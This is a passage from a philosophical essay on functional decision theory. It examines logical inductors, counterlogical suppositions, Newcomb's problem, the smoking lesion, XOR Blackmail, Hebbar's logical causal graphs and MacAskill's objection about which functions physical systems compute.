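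*W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ), for all days *n* and all assignments *W* consistent with *D*ₙ

have a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not.

This definition also covers profits from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for a total of 5 dollars. If someone then proves "A or B", at least one set of shares must be worth 10 dollars. The trader is therefore at least 5 dollars ahead, even if neither A nor B has a proof.

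A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, gives the intuition that if prices never came to reflect a pattern that a program could identify efficiently, a clever trader could use the pattern to exploit the market. The criterion weakens the Dutch book argument much as Hacking wanted. A reasoner is at fault if an efficient strategy can take unlimited money from her, but not merely because someone knows a digit that she doesn't.

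It is not obvious that any market could meet this standard, because prices and traders' orders depend on each other. For example, the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, in which case traders should buy it. At 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell. If they switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices, so that between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells there is one at which it does neither. Their algorithm, which a computer could run in principle, combines more and more traders into one as the days pass and sets prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

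### What the prices settle about pi

By day *n*, a trader has enough time to compute the *n*th digit of pi. The main example in *Logical Induction* therefore uses much later digits, at positions given by the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that the fourth position is already too large to write out in full. Let φₙ be the sentence that the digit at the *n*th of these positions is a 7.

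Suppose the price of φₙ keeps falling to around 5 cents. A trader can buy whenever this happens, while never holding more than one unsettled share at a time. If a tenth of the sentences it buys are true, each share pays 10 cents on average, and its profits grow without limit. If the price kept rising to 15 cents, another trader could make money by selling. Since nobody can exploit a logical inductor, its price for φₙ on day *n* must get closer and closer to 10 cents:

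Pₙ(φₙ) − 0.1 → 0 as *n* grows

The argument depends on the digits looking random to the traders, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of these positions at which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues assume this about pi without proving it. The price of each φₙ eventually goes to 0 or 1, so 10 cents is the right price only until someone can find out the digit.

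Logical inductors can also anticipate proofs. If a program can efficiently write down an endless series of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1 dollar, even if the theorem's proof is far too long to have been found by then. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

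This result is useful to followers of FDT. Suppose that an agent's function and a predictor's model of it provably agree on each problem in a series, though running either takes a very long time. A program can then easily list the theorems "the two agree on problem *n*". A logical inductor will become almost certain that they agree on each new problem while still unsure what either returns. Yudkowsky's observer of the two calculators had beliefs of this form, and the theory explains how a reasoner could form them without already knowing the answers.

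These guarantees concern the long run, and no program can compute in general how long convergence will take. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the market would still be a logical inductor. So the theory shows that a policy of giving distant digits of pi a credence of 0.1 does well over many of them and that alternatives lose money, but it doesn't imply that our bettor should give one particular digit 0.1 today. The long-run result still seems a good enough reason to call her credence rational, since we judge credences about single coin tosses in much the same way.

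The theory can't satisfy every demand people have made of a mathematical reasoner. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that someone who checks more and more cases of a general claim, and would eventually check them all, should approach certainty of it. No computable method can do this and also have credences that are fully consistent in the limit. Logical inductors also don't answer Savage's question about the effort that thinking takes. The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and it can't be directed to work on the digit the bettor was asked about.

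*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) also considers bets on remote digits, but it is about choices instead of beliefs. Its agents face a series of decisions. They keep testing efficiently computable hypotheses about what their options will earn, and follow those whose predicted earnings are realized. Offered tickets on one unpredictable digit after another, such an agent learns to value each at about a tenth of the prize. But it learns what an option is worth by taking it, which is not much help with an option that the agent's function, as a matter of mathematics, never selects.

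### "If it is false" and "if it were false"

Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on any such theory when they defend FDT by pointing to how mathematicians reason about unproved conjectures. Their example is the statement "the twin prime conjecture is false". The conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Either the conjecture or its denial probably contradicts the axioms of arithmetic.

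The example shows that people can reason about an impossible statement as long as they don't know it is impossible. But a mathematician who says "if the conjecture *is* false, there is a largest pair" is treating its falsehood as something she might learn. A follower of FDT has to answer a different question, even though it too is about mathematics. She needs to know what would be true if her function *were* to return something else.

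Suppose the bettor runs a program that is right 99% of the time and otherwise prints one of the nine wrong digits at random. It prints 3. Her credence that the digit is 7 falls from 0.1 to about 0.001, but she can still consider the possibility:

- If the digit *is* 7, the program has made a mistake.
- If the digit *were* 7, the program would very probably have printed 7.

Both sentences seem right. For the first, she holds fixed what she has seen and concludes that the program made a mistake. For the second, she holds fixed the program's reliability and lets what it printed change with the digit. Her credences give her only the first, since she is certain of a mistake conditional on the digit being 7. The second requires something like surgery on a graph with an arrow from the digit to the screen. FDT uses suppositions of the second kind, because an agent who imagines a different output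 has to imagine the predictor's model returning a different result rather than making a mistake.

The distinction is easy to miss in the usual Newcomb's problem. The agent has not seen the forecast, so both kinds of supposition lead her to the same conclusion about the box.

Mathematicians sometimes keep reasoning about a supposition after someone has refuted it. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician would have said that if the theorem was false, some elliptic curves were not "modular", meaning that they lacked a certain link to another part of mathematics. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, it has been just as correct, by ordinary logic, to say that if it were false, 1 would equal 2. Garrabrant and colleagues find the older answer more reasonable, and most people would probably agree. This example is better evidence for FDT than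 the twin prime conjecture because it concerns a supposition that everyone knows to be false.

But the older answer relies on which results mathematicians had already proved. Kenneth Ribet had proved in the 1980s that any counterexample to Fermat's theorem would yield a curve that was not modular. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, then proved that all curves of the relevant kind are modular. In 1993, mathematicians were sure of Ribet's result and unsure about modularity, so they would have inferred from a counterexample that some of these curves were not modular. Today they know both results, and someone who supposes that Fermat's theorem is false could give up either one. Giving up Wiles's leads to the familiar answer, but logic doesn't favour that choice, and the order in which people happened to prove the two results seems a poor reason for it. A follower of FDT faces the same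 kind of choice once she knows what her function returns, because she has to decide whether to keep the forecast or its match with the function.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent doesn't need to reason about impossibilities in general, only about how a predictor's forecast would change if her own decision procedure had a different output. They think people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and at working out what follows. That is true, but someone who wonders what her friends would expect if she were less reliable is probably imagining a different character, which she could have had. This skill is therefore evidence that people can use the contingent reading of FDT, but little evidence about whether they can reason about a known function returning an output it cannot return.

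### Conditioning before and after the proof

A table shows what an agent in Newcomb's problem can work out from credences alone. Suppose she knows which function she computes but has not worked out its output. Her credence that it returns "one box" is 0.6, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever output it returns.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function returns "one box" | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
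| Function returns "two boxes" | 0.004 | 0.396 | 0.4 |

Given that the function returns "two boxes", the probability that the box is full is 0.004 / 0.4 = 0.01. Given that it returns "one box", the probability is 0.594 / 0.6 = 0.99. Taking two boxes is therefore worth 11,000 dollars to her and taking one box is worth 990,000 dollars. These are the same values as in FDT's calculation, but she has not used a graph or an intervention. The starting credence of 0.6 makes no difference to these values, provided it is neither 0 nor 1.

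A causal decision theorist could accept every number in this table. She would add up the first column to get a probability of 0.598 that the box is full, and use that probability for both options. Taking one box would be worth 598,000 dollars and taking both 599,000. So uncertainty about the function's output does not decide between the theories. An agent who conditions on the output is following a version of EDT, and she still has to justify doing so.

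Now suppose she proves that her function returns "one box":

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function returns "one box" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Function returns "two boxes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability that the box is full, given that the function returns "two boxes", is now 0 / 0, which is undefined. She can no longer work out what taking both boxes is worth, even though nothing about the boxes or the predictor has changed.

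Keeping a little doubt would make the fraction defined again, but the result may be useless. A logical inductor's prices are only approximately right on any given day, and small errors matter a great deal when we divide one tiny price by another. Suppose the price of "two boxes" has fallen to 0.00003, and the price of "two boxes and the box is full" should be a hundredth of that but is 0.00002. The conditional probability of a full box is then about 0.67 instead of 0.01. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner that has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent. The probability of A given B would then be 1,200%, so they cap such values at 100%.

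When a sentence has a price of zero, they define every probability conditional on it as 1. They adopt this rule for convenience in their proofs, and mention that one could justify it by the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. Applied to the second table, the rule makes both a full box and an empty box certain given "two boxes". This is a numerical version of vacuism, and it leads to the same impossible value of $1,002,000 for taking both boxes.

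An agent that conditions a logical inductor on "my function returns 'two boxes'" has no guarantee of sensible prices if that sentence is false. "Logical Induction" proves that conditioning a logical inductor on any sentence gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence. But if the sentence is false, the enlarged set of axioms is inconsistent. Eventually its theorems rule out every assignment of truth values, and after that there is no way to value a trader's shares. No trader can then make unlimited gains by the official definition, so the theorem still holds, but any prices at all would satisfy the criterion.

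Garrabrant and colleagues think a logical inductor probably has reasonable credences about what follows from a false sentence long before that sentence is refuted, but they have no guarantee of it. The agent could also go back to the credences she had before the proof, though she would need to say how far back to go. Some theories of probability take conditional probabilities as basic, which allows conditioning on an event that has probability zero but is still possible, such as a dart landing on one exact point. But when the condition is a contradiction, the usual theories of this kind give every statement probability 1.

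### Are the supposed credences still probabilities?

Graph surgery avoids the division by zero, but Schwarz doubts that the agent's resulting credences are probabilities. When she supposes that her function returns "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic. If she were unsure whether 0 equals 1, she could hardly work out anything else. But elementary arithmetic implies that her function returns "one box". So her revised credences assign probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic and probability 0 to something they imply. This violates the same rule that prohibited the bettor's credence of 0.1.

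Schwarz thinks this affects how FDT can be defended. Decision theorists often defend expected utility with a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if she were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that one such theorem, by James Joyce, covers FDT as well as its rivals. Joyce's theorem applies only if an agent's credences still obey the probability axioms after she supposes something, so if Schwarz is right, it does not cover FDT.

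Followers of FDT can reply that others have this problem too. Anyone who is unsure of a mathematical fact violates the classical probability axioms, and the bettor did so before she supposed anything. This is a good reply for an agent who doesn't yet know what her function returns, since her uncertainty is consistent with Hacking's weaker rules. It doesn't help an agent who does know, because the other output is no longer possible for her, even in Hacking's sense.

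Kocurek has an answer that covers both. He distinguishes the logical words that an agent uses in her own thinking from those that a theorist uses to describe her. Consider an intuitionist, a logician who does not accept that every statement is either true or false. She may be less than certain of "A or not A", which seems to violate the axioms. But the "not" in that sentence is hers. With ¬ and ∨ for her "not" and "or", and − and ∪ for the theorist's, we can have both:

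P(A ∨ ¬A) < 1 and P(A ∪ −A) = 1

There is no conflict, because the axioms of probability apply to the theorist's "not" and "or" rather than the agent's. Similarly, an agent might suppose a contradiction in her own words and give it probability 1. The theorist still gives probability 0 to the claim that a sentence both is and is not true in the same scenario, in the sense of "true" that probabilities apply to.

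The theorist would not describe A as both true and untrue in any scenario, whatever the agent means by her words there.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can therefore spread her credence over scenarios in which she would describe arithmetic as normal and her function as returning "two boxes". She might give 0.01 to those in which the opaque box is full and 0.99 to those in which it is empty. These credences add up to 1 and make taking both boxes worth 11,000 dollars. Logical inductors already work in a similar way. The assignments that determine what a trader's shares are worth need only respect "and", "or" and "not" and agree with the theorems proved so far. Until the relevant proof is found, some assignments treat both the axioms of arithmetic and the claim that the function returns "two boxes" as true.

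Kocurek's distinction answers the charge that supposing something impossible must destroy the agent's probabilities. But Schwarz has another objection to what Yudkowsky and Soares say about Joyce's theorem, and the distinction doesn't answer it because it has nothing to do with logic. The theorem requires an agent evaluating an act to suppose that she performs it. If FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmailers, and they can foresee this, then probably nobody blackmails her and she never gets to refuse.

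The distinction also leaves the agent free to choose other numbers. If she gave 0.99 to the scenarios where the box is full and 0.01 to those where it is empty, her credences would still obey the axioms, and she would take both boxes.

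## A gene, a blackmailer's letter and conditional probabilities

An agent who has not yet worked out what her function returns does not have to invent numbers, because she already has credences about what goes with each output. In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on the two outputs gave her 990,000 dollars for one box and 11,000 for both, exactly as surgery on the graph did. She might therefore drop the graph and choose the output with the highest conditional value:

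argmax over *a* of E(*V* | FDT(*P*, *x*) = *a*)

This is the evidential version of FDT that some functional decision theorists hoped for. But Yudkowsky and Soares criticise followers of EDT for preserving every correlation between their acts and the world, "even where there is no mechanism underlying the persistence". A follower of this version would preserve every correlation between her decision function's output and the world, so the criticism seems to apply to her also.

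Avoiding the graph would still be attractive because, as Schwarz points out in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, probabilistic independence is much better understood than causal independence. Philosophers have long argued about what a cause is, and logical arrows are even less well understood.

Conditioning on the function's output also avoids one of the problems with conditioning on the act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent can take 1 dollar or 100 dollars. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she must pay 1,000 dollars for a hospital check-up. Suppose she follows EDT and is nearly sure that she will take the 1 dollar unless a ray hits her. Taking the 100 dollars would then mean that she had been hit, so she values it at 100 − 1,000 = −900 dollars and takes the 1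 dollar. If she instead conditions on her function returning "100", she expects to take the 100 dollars without being hit, so she values that output at almost 100 dollars.

### A predictor who reads genes

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a case in which the graph seems to matter. Some people are born with a gene that makes them much more likely to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor checks for the gene instead of modeling anyone's reasoning, and fills the opaque box for people who lack it.

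To put numbers on this, suppose that half of all people carry the gene, that 90% of carriers take both boxes, and that 10% of non-carriers do. An agent who doesn't know whether she is a carrier, and whose credences match these figures, will think it 90% likely that she lacks the gene if her function returns "one box", and 10% likely if it returns "two boxes". The evidential version of FDT then gives:

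- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

She takes one box, but FDT is supposed to recommend taking both, since the predictor's forecast would be the same whatever her function returned. In a graph, the gene would influence which function she computes and what is in the box, and no arrow would run from the function's output to either. Setting the output leaves her credence that the box is full at 0.5, so the expected value is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

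Bentham's Bulldog concludes that dropping the graph turns FDT into updateless EDT. An agent who follows updateless EDT chooses the act that she would have expected, before observing anything, to go with the best results. In an interview published as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano treats whether to be updateless as a separate question from whether to be causal or evidential, so all four combinations are possible. FDT's equation is already updateless, because the agent's observation appears only in the name of the node and she doesn't condition on it. Replacing the intervention with conditioning, and changing nothing else, therefore gives updateless EDT.

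### The smoking lesion

The gene case is a variant of the smoking lesion, an older problem that philosophers have used against EDT since around 1980. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer $1,000,000. If people smoke exactly when they have the lesion, the figures match those in Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT smokes, but a follower of EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that she has the lesion.

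Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends one-boxing and smoking. In their graph for the smoking lesion problem, the lesion can't change what a mathematical function returns, but it can affect which function someone computes. They therefore include two functions, one for an agent who enjoys smoking and one for an agent who slightly dislikes it, and the lesion determines which of them controls the agent's body. She can't tell which she is running. When she sets the output of the smoking-lover's function to "smoke", her probability *p* of having the lesion stays the same, and she gains 1,000 dollars if that function is in control, so smoking raises her expected payoff by 1,000*p* dollars.

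Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that the problem is "badly confused". It requires an agent who doesn't know what she enjoys. Ellery Eells argued that a follower of EDT who does know should smoke, a reply known as the tickle defence. If the lesion works by giving people a craving, someone who feels the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion. Among people who share the craving, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than those who refrain, so she learns nothing more about it from her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a follower of EDT would be wrong to apply the figures to herself. If everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. They advise philosophers to abandon the problem.

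Bentham's Bulldog argues that followers of EDT do better here because they are less likely to smoke and so will be healthier on average. This doesn't follow, because smoking has no effect on health in this story and adopting EDT doesn't change whether someone has the lesion. Unless the lesion also makes people less likely to adopt EDT, its followers will get cancer as often as anyone else and miss out on the pleasure of smoking.

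Christiano gives a more general version of Eells's defense of EDT in *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* (2022). He recommends that an agent condition on everything that goes into her decision as well as on the decision itself. If she does this and her credences fit a causal graph that includes her own reasoning, she will act as a CDT agent with the same graph would. In the gene case, if carriers take both boxes because they find the dominance argument convincing, an agent who knows how convincing she finds it can ignore her choice as evidence about her genes. A commenter on Christiano's post objects that agents often can't observe all the inputs to their own decisions and have no reason to ignore what they might learn about the hidden ones.

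These replies make the gene case less damaging than it looks, since an agent with enough self-knowledge would take both boxes. But they don't restore FDT's distinction between a gene test and a model of the agent, which is that only the model's result depends on her decision function. In the evidential version, the two differ only if she happens to know enough about herself to explain away one correlation and not the other.

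### XOR Blackmail

Self-knowledge doesn't help EDT in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do if she received a certain letter, which asks for 1,000 dollars. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of these statements is true:

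- She has no termites, and she would pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she would refuse.

"XOR" is the computer scientist's name for "one or the other but not both". The letter explains this rule, the predictor never errs, and the letter has arrived. Her losses in dollars depend on her policy as follows:

| | Policy: pay if the letter comes | Policy: refuse if the letter comes |
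|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter comes, loses 1,000 | No letter, loses 0 |
| Termites | No letter, loses 1,000,000 | Letter comes, loses 1,000,000 |

A follower of EDT conditions on having received the letter. Given that she pays, she certainly has no termites and expects to lose 1,000 dollars. Given that she refuses, she certainly has them and expects to lose 1,000,000 dollars. She therefore pays, and would do so even if she knew her own desires perfectly and already knew that she was going to pay. Anyone who can predict her can take her money this way whenever her house has no termites, although paying does nothing about termites.

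A follower of FDT sets the output of her function on receiving the letter. This changes whether the letter comes but not her original probability *p* that the house is infested. Her expected losses are:

- pay: 1,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000,000*p*
- refuse: 1,000,000*p*

Paying costs 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars more on average, so she refuses. If *p* is 1%, for example, she expects to lose 10,990 dollars as someone who pays and 10,000 as someone who refuses. A follower of CDT refuses too, but she thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had both the letter and the termites. A follower of FDT with termites thinks that if she were someone who paid, she would have had the termites without the letter.

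The evidential version of FDT handles this case correctly, although Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a failure of conditioning. Its follower asks how likely termites were given that her function returns "pay" on receiving the letter, but she doesn't condition on the letter itself. Unless her policy was already correlated with termites, the answer is *p* for either output, so she gets the same two sums and refuses. The ordinary follower of EDT pays because conditioning on the letter correlates its two causes, the termites and her policy, just as conditioning on a wet pavement correlates rain and the sprinkler.

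An agent in XOR Blackmail therefore has a reason to ignore the letter when she compares policies, and she can compare them without a graph. The case would support the graph only if we added something like the gene. For example, if careless people were more likely both to have termites and to refuse to pay, a follower of updateless EDT might pay because people who pay are more likely to have sound houses.

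### Correlations among algorithms

A defender of the evidential version might add a rule that excludes genes and lesions. Bentham's Bulldog considers an agent who uses her conditional credences only for the outputs of other algorithms. For each option, she asks what a predictor's program or a twin would return if her own function returned that option, and she holds everything else fixed. Cancer is not an algorithm's output, so she would hold it fixed and smoke.

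This rule is easy to get around by adding a computer to the story. Suppose the lesion itself is harmless, but an algorithm checks whether she has it and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. The algorithm's output is now correlated with hers, so she refrains from smoking. The gene case needs even less change, because the predictor could use a program to read her DNA. The program's result would still be just as closely correlated with her choice and just as independent of her reasoning.

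This seems to refute the proposed rule. An agent who follows FDT needs to know which algorithms would return something different if hers did, but outputs can be correlated for other reasons. Levinstein and Soares describe the correlation between a player and a twin who runs the same algorithm as "not spurious", but this description gives no way to tell which correlations are spurious. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and doubts that any measure of similarity between algorithms could draw this distinction without relying on how often their outputs match or on irrelevant resemblances, such as a shared sense of humour.

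A commenter on the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong suggests using deduction instead. The agent assumes that her function returns "cooperate" and deduces what follows from that and the code. If she can prove that her twin's program always returns what hers does, she can count on the twin to cooperate. She can't deduce anything about a gene from her function's output, so she would take both boxes when the predictor reads DNA. The suggestion works well for exact copies, but it doesn't help with a predictor who is right 99% of the time if she can't prove that its program agrees with hers in any particular case. An agent who reasons from what she can prove about her own output also risks the mistakes of the five-and-ten problem.

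### Three ways to look for logical arrows

In *Operationalizing FDT*, Vivek Hebbar keeps the graph but tries to derive it from credences. He believes some mathematical facts cause others. For example, the fact that an agent's algorithm takes one box causes the predictor to put in the million. Hebbar also considers the fact that exactly two pairs of powers of 3 and 5 are 2 apart (3 and 5, and 27 and 25), which he takes to be the effect of another arithmetical fact, not its cause. He thinks we can define the graph's arrows by patterns of conditional independence, as statisticians do for ordinary causes.

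An agent's credences can reveal the direction of some arrows between mathematical facts, even though the facts themselves never vary. For example, an agent who hasn't computed two distant digits of pi may treat them as independent, with credence 0.5 that each is odd. If she learns that they are not both odd, her credence that the first is odd falls to 1/3. If she then learns that the second is odd, it falls to 0. Similarly, rain and a sprinkler can be independent until she learns whether the pavement is wet. The arrows should therefore run from each digit to the statement that both are odd, just as they run from rain and the sprinkler to the wet pavement.

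The pattern disappears once she has computed both digits. Hebbar considers three sources for suitable credences or for a substitute.

The simplest option is whatever model of the world the agent already uses to make decisions under logical uncertainty. She would have to forget the values of the facts while remembering how they are related. Hebbar has no specific method for this, but suggests that the agent might return to a past state or erase some of her arguments.

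If the agent's credences come from a logical inductor, she could use its prices from an earlier day. This is a definite procedure, but someone has to choose the day. Very early prices may not yet reflect the link between her function and the predictor's model, while much later prices will already include the outputs. She needs a day in between, when the prices make it nearly certain that the function and the model agree but leave their output uncertain, and nobody can say in general when that is.

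Hebbar's remaining proposal does without ignorance altogether. It borrows from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Two texts share information if a program can print both more briefly than two separate programs could. Hebbar applies the idea to proofs. With L(*A*) for the length of the shortest proof of *A*, two facts are dependent if:

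L(*A* and *B*) < L(*A*) + L(*B*)

For example, if the shortest proofs of two facts take 100 and 80 lines, and the shortest proof of both together takes 150, the two facts share 30 lines of reasoning. Since people are often confident of a statement without a proof, Hebbar would extend the measure to heuristic arguments, which make a statement plausible without proving it. An agent could use this measure even after she has worked out what her function returns, when her conditional probabilities are useless.

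This proposal comes closest to answering Bentham's Bulldog. Calculating what an agent's function returns has much in common with calculating what an accurate model of her returns, and very little with searching her DNA, however well the results match. But the answer depends on which heuristic arguments we allow. "She has the gene, and most carriers take both boxes" is a reasonable heuristic argument about her output, and it shares its main premise with the predictor's argument. To exclude the gene, we would have to allow only arguments from her code, which means deciding in advance what sort of connection counts.

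A commenter on Hebbar's post also objects that the measure can't represent negative dependence. One fact can make another less likely, but a proof of the first can never make the second harder to prove. The measure is also symmetric, so the direction of an arrow would have to come from comparisons with other facts, as it does with credences. Hebbar says he would want to check that the resulting graphs match his intuitions about logical causes, but he hasn't yet done so.

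### Several graphs for the same credences

Patterns of independence don't always determine the arrows' directions. If *A* and *C* are dependent, but independent once *B* is known, the arrows could run from *A* to *B* to *C*, from *C* to *B* to *A*, or from *B* to both *A* and *C*. With only two facts, an arrow in either direction fits any credences.

This matters in Newcomb's problem. Suppose again that an agent has credence 0.6 that her function returns "one box" and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, so that her credence in a full box is 0.598. She can draw an arrow from her output to the contents of the box, or from the contents to her output, and either graph reproduces all her credences exactly. But surgery on the output gives different results:

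| Arrow | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| From the output to the box | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| From the box to the output | 598,000 | 599,000 |

Hebbar calls this the biggest obstacle to his view. He replies that real causal graphs contain many more facts, so if one thing doesn't cause another, we can probably find some pattern of dependence that shows it. He also says the rules of conditional independence are the only part of causation he cares about.

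Adding a fact helps here. Suppose the agent is also 99% confident that the predictor's equipment is working accurately. The equipment's accuracy is independent of what her function returns, but not of the forecast. Her confidence in the equipment would be 99.3% if she learned that the forecast was "one box" and 98.5% if she learned that it was "two boxes". This pattern fits arrows from her output and the equipment to the forecast, and rules out arrows from the forecast and the equipment to her output. But if her credence that her function returns "one box" had been 0.5 instead of 0.6, accuracy would have been independent of the forecast too, and either graph would have fitted. It is strange that she can tell which way the arrow runs only when she isn't evenly divided about what she will do.

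A commenter raised the same objection to Christiano, pointing out that the chains *A* → *B* → *C* and *A* ← *B* ← *C* reflect the same beliefs. Christiano replied that they no longer do once the agent includes her decision. If the decision influences *A*, it is correlated with *C* in the first case and independent of *C* in the second. He is right, and this is enough for a follower of EDT, who only wants to know what her decision is correlated with. But he assumes that the arrow between the decision and *A* starts at the decision, and the direction of that arrow is in dispute for an agent in Newcomb's problem.

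An agent can learn from her credences which facts are connected and, with luck, the direction of some of the connections, but not why she should hold one set of connections fixed when she imagines a different output. A causal decision theorist could accept every arrow that Hebbar's tests reveal and still intervene on the act.

### A proof in place of a letter

Hebbar tests his own intuitions with a logical version of XOR Blackmail. An agent finds a proof, very early in life and before she has heard of updatelessness, that she will either die soon or burn 10 dollars, but not both. She also finds that burning the money is not a logical cause of her survival. Hebbar asks whether she should burn it.

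In the original case, she could refuse to pay by ignoring the letter when she compared policies. Here she has learned of the connection by reasoning, so declining to update on observations doesn't remove it. An evidential agent who keeps the proof in mind burns the money, because conditional on burning it, she survives. An agent who followed the commenter's proposal to use deduction in place of correlation would also have to burn it, because her survival follows from the assumption that she burns it. If she instead cuts the arrows into her output, burning the money doesn't change her chance of dying, so she keeps the 10 dollars.

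Hebbar lists several responses without settling on one. An agent might pay for evidential reasons, or refuse because burning money doesn't prevent death. She might also refuse because, before finding the proof, she would have wanted to commit to refusing. Refusing for this last reason would make her updateless about logic as well as about what she sees, and it would let an evidential agent keep her money without using a causal graph.

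She might also reject the story. Ordinarily, the agent learns of the connection from a trustworthy predictor's letter. But Hebbar's version of FDT never updates on observations, to avoid the double counting that arises when one decision is credited with the acts of many copies. It is hard to see how such an agent could prove that she will either burn the money or die unless one really did depend on the other. Hebbar allows that this may not be a good enough reason to dismiss the case, since a judgment about the right choice perhaps shouldn't rest on a conceivable situation turning out to be impossible. He remains very uncertain whether his own intuitions are evidential or based on logical causes.

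## A calculator with reversed signs and the identity of functions

Hebbar's tests compare one mathematical fact with another. To use them, an agent must first know which functions the physical systems around her compute. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence in terms of systems that compute the same function, but they do not explain what determines which function a system computes.

### The foreign calculator

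MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that anything makes it true that two physical processes compute the same function. He imagines a calculator from a foreign country that works like ours, except that it displays a minus sign only when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, ours shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign of the answer, so it computes a different function. But perhaps people in the foreign country use the sign to mark positive numbers and leave it off negative ones. Both calculators then compute the same function and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no further fact about whether they run the same algorithm. He says the same of a predictor who simulates the agent. FDT recommends taking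 one box if we interpret the simulation as computing the agent's function, and both if we interpret it as computing something else.

A commenter on MacAskill's post replies that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. An agent whose simulation prints "une boîte" when she says "one box" can compare the pair "one box, une boîte" with the pair "two boxes, deux boîtes". This seems a good answer to the worry about meaning. If a machine puts in the million whenever the simulation prints a certain symbol, the agent needs to know which of her outputs corresponds to that symbol, but not what anyone takes the symbol to mean.

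Relabelling is too easy if we consider only one input and two possible outputs, because we can then match an agent's choice to anything with two states, such as a lamp that is on or off. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog recommends the philosopher David Chalmers's account of what it takes to run an algorithm. On that account, the parts of the physical system must correspond to the parts of the computation, and must change as the computation requires even for inputs that the system never receives. The lamp fails this test, but the two calculators pass as one algorithm with different labels.

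Even a strict test might not exclude every unwanted match. MacAskill points out that on most accounts of computation, a single physical process runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to be isomorphic to the agent's decision function. If she then supposed that her function returned something else, she would also have to suppose that the economy was different, and that difference could outweigh whatever was at stake in her choice.

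She can't ignore the match just because it is a coincidence, since her distant twin also matches her by coincidence and FDT recommends cooperating with that twin. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, agrees that a satisfactory theory should not make the economy depend on her choice, and calls this problem one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory. He adds that anyone who thinks suffering depends on what a brain computes also has to assume there are facts about computation. That is fair, but FDT also has to determine which computations would change along with the agent's.

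### Programs that are almost the same

For exact copies, Levinstein and Soares require any theory of counterlogicals to make all instances of a function move in "subjunctive lock-step". They want near copies to vary together too, but have no theory of when this happens. Bentham's Bulldog asks how there could be one. He asks whether changing his own algorithm would change his brother's, or whether changing one version of an AI model would change the next.

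Suppose two programs, *f* and *g*, play a Prisoner's Dilemma and use the same subroutine to score the situation from 0 to 100. Program *f* cooperates if the score is above 50, and *g* cooperates if it is above 55. The score is 80, so both cooperate.

If *f* had returned "defect" because the score was 30, *g* would have defected too, but not if *f* had defected because its threshold was 90. Supposing only that *f* returned "defect" doesn't specify which of these happened, so it doesn't determine whether *g* would have defected.

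Graph surgery implies that *f* should defect, which is not the answer Levinstein and Soares want. The natural graph has arrows from the score to the outputs of *f* and *g*. When *f* sets its own output to "defect", it cuts the arrow from the score to that output and leaves the score at 80, so *g* still cooperates and *f* does better by defecting. If the thresholds had been equal, the two programs would have shared a single output node, and *f* would have cooperated. The five-point difference in thresholds would therefore reverse FDT's advice, even though it has no effect on what either program does here.

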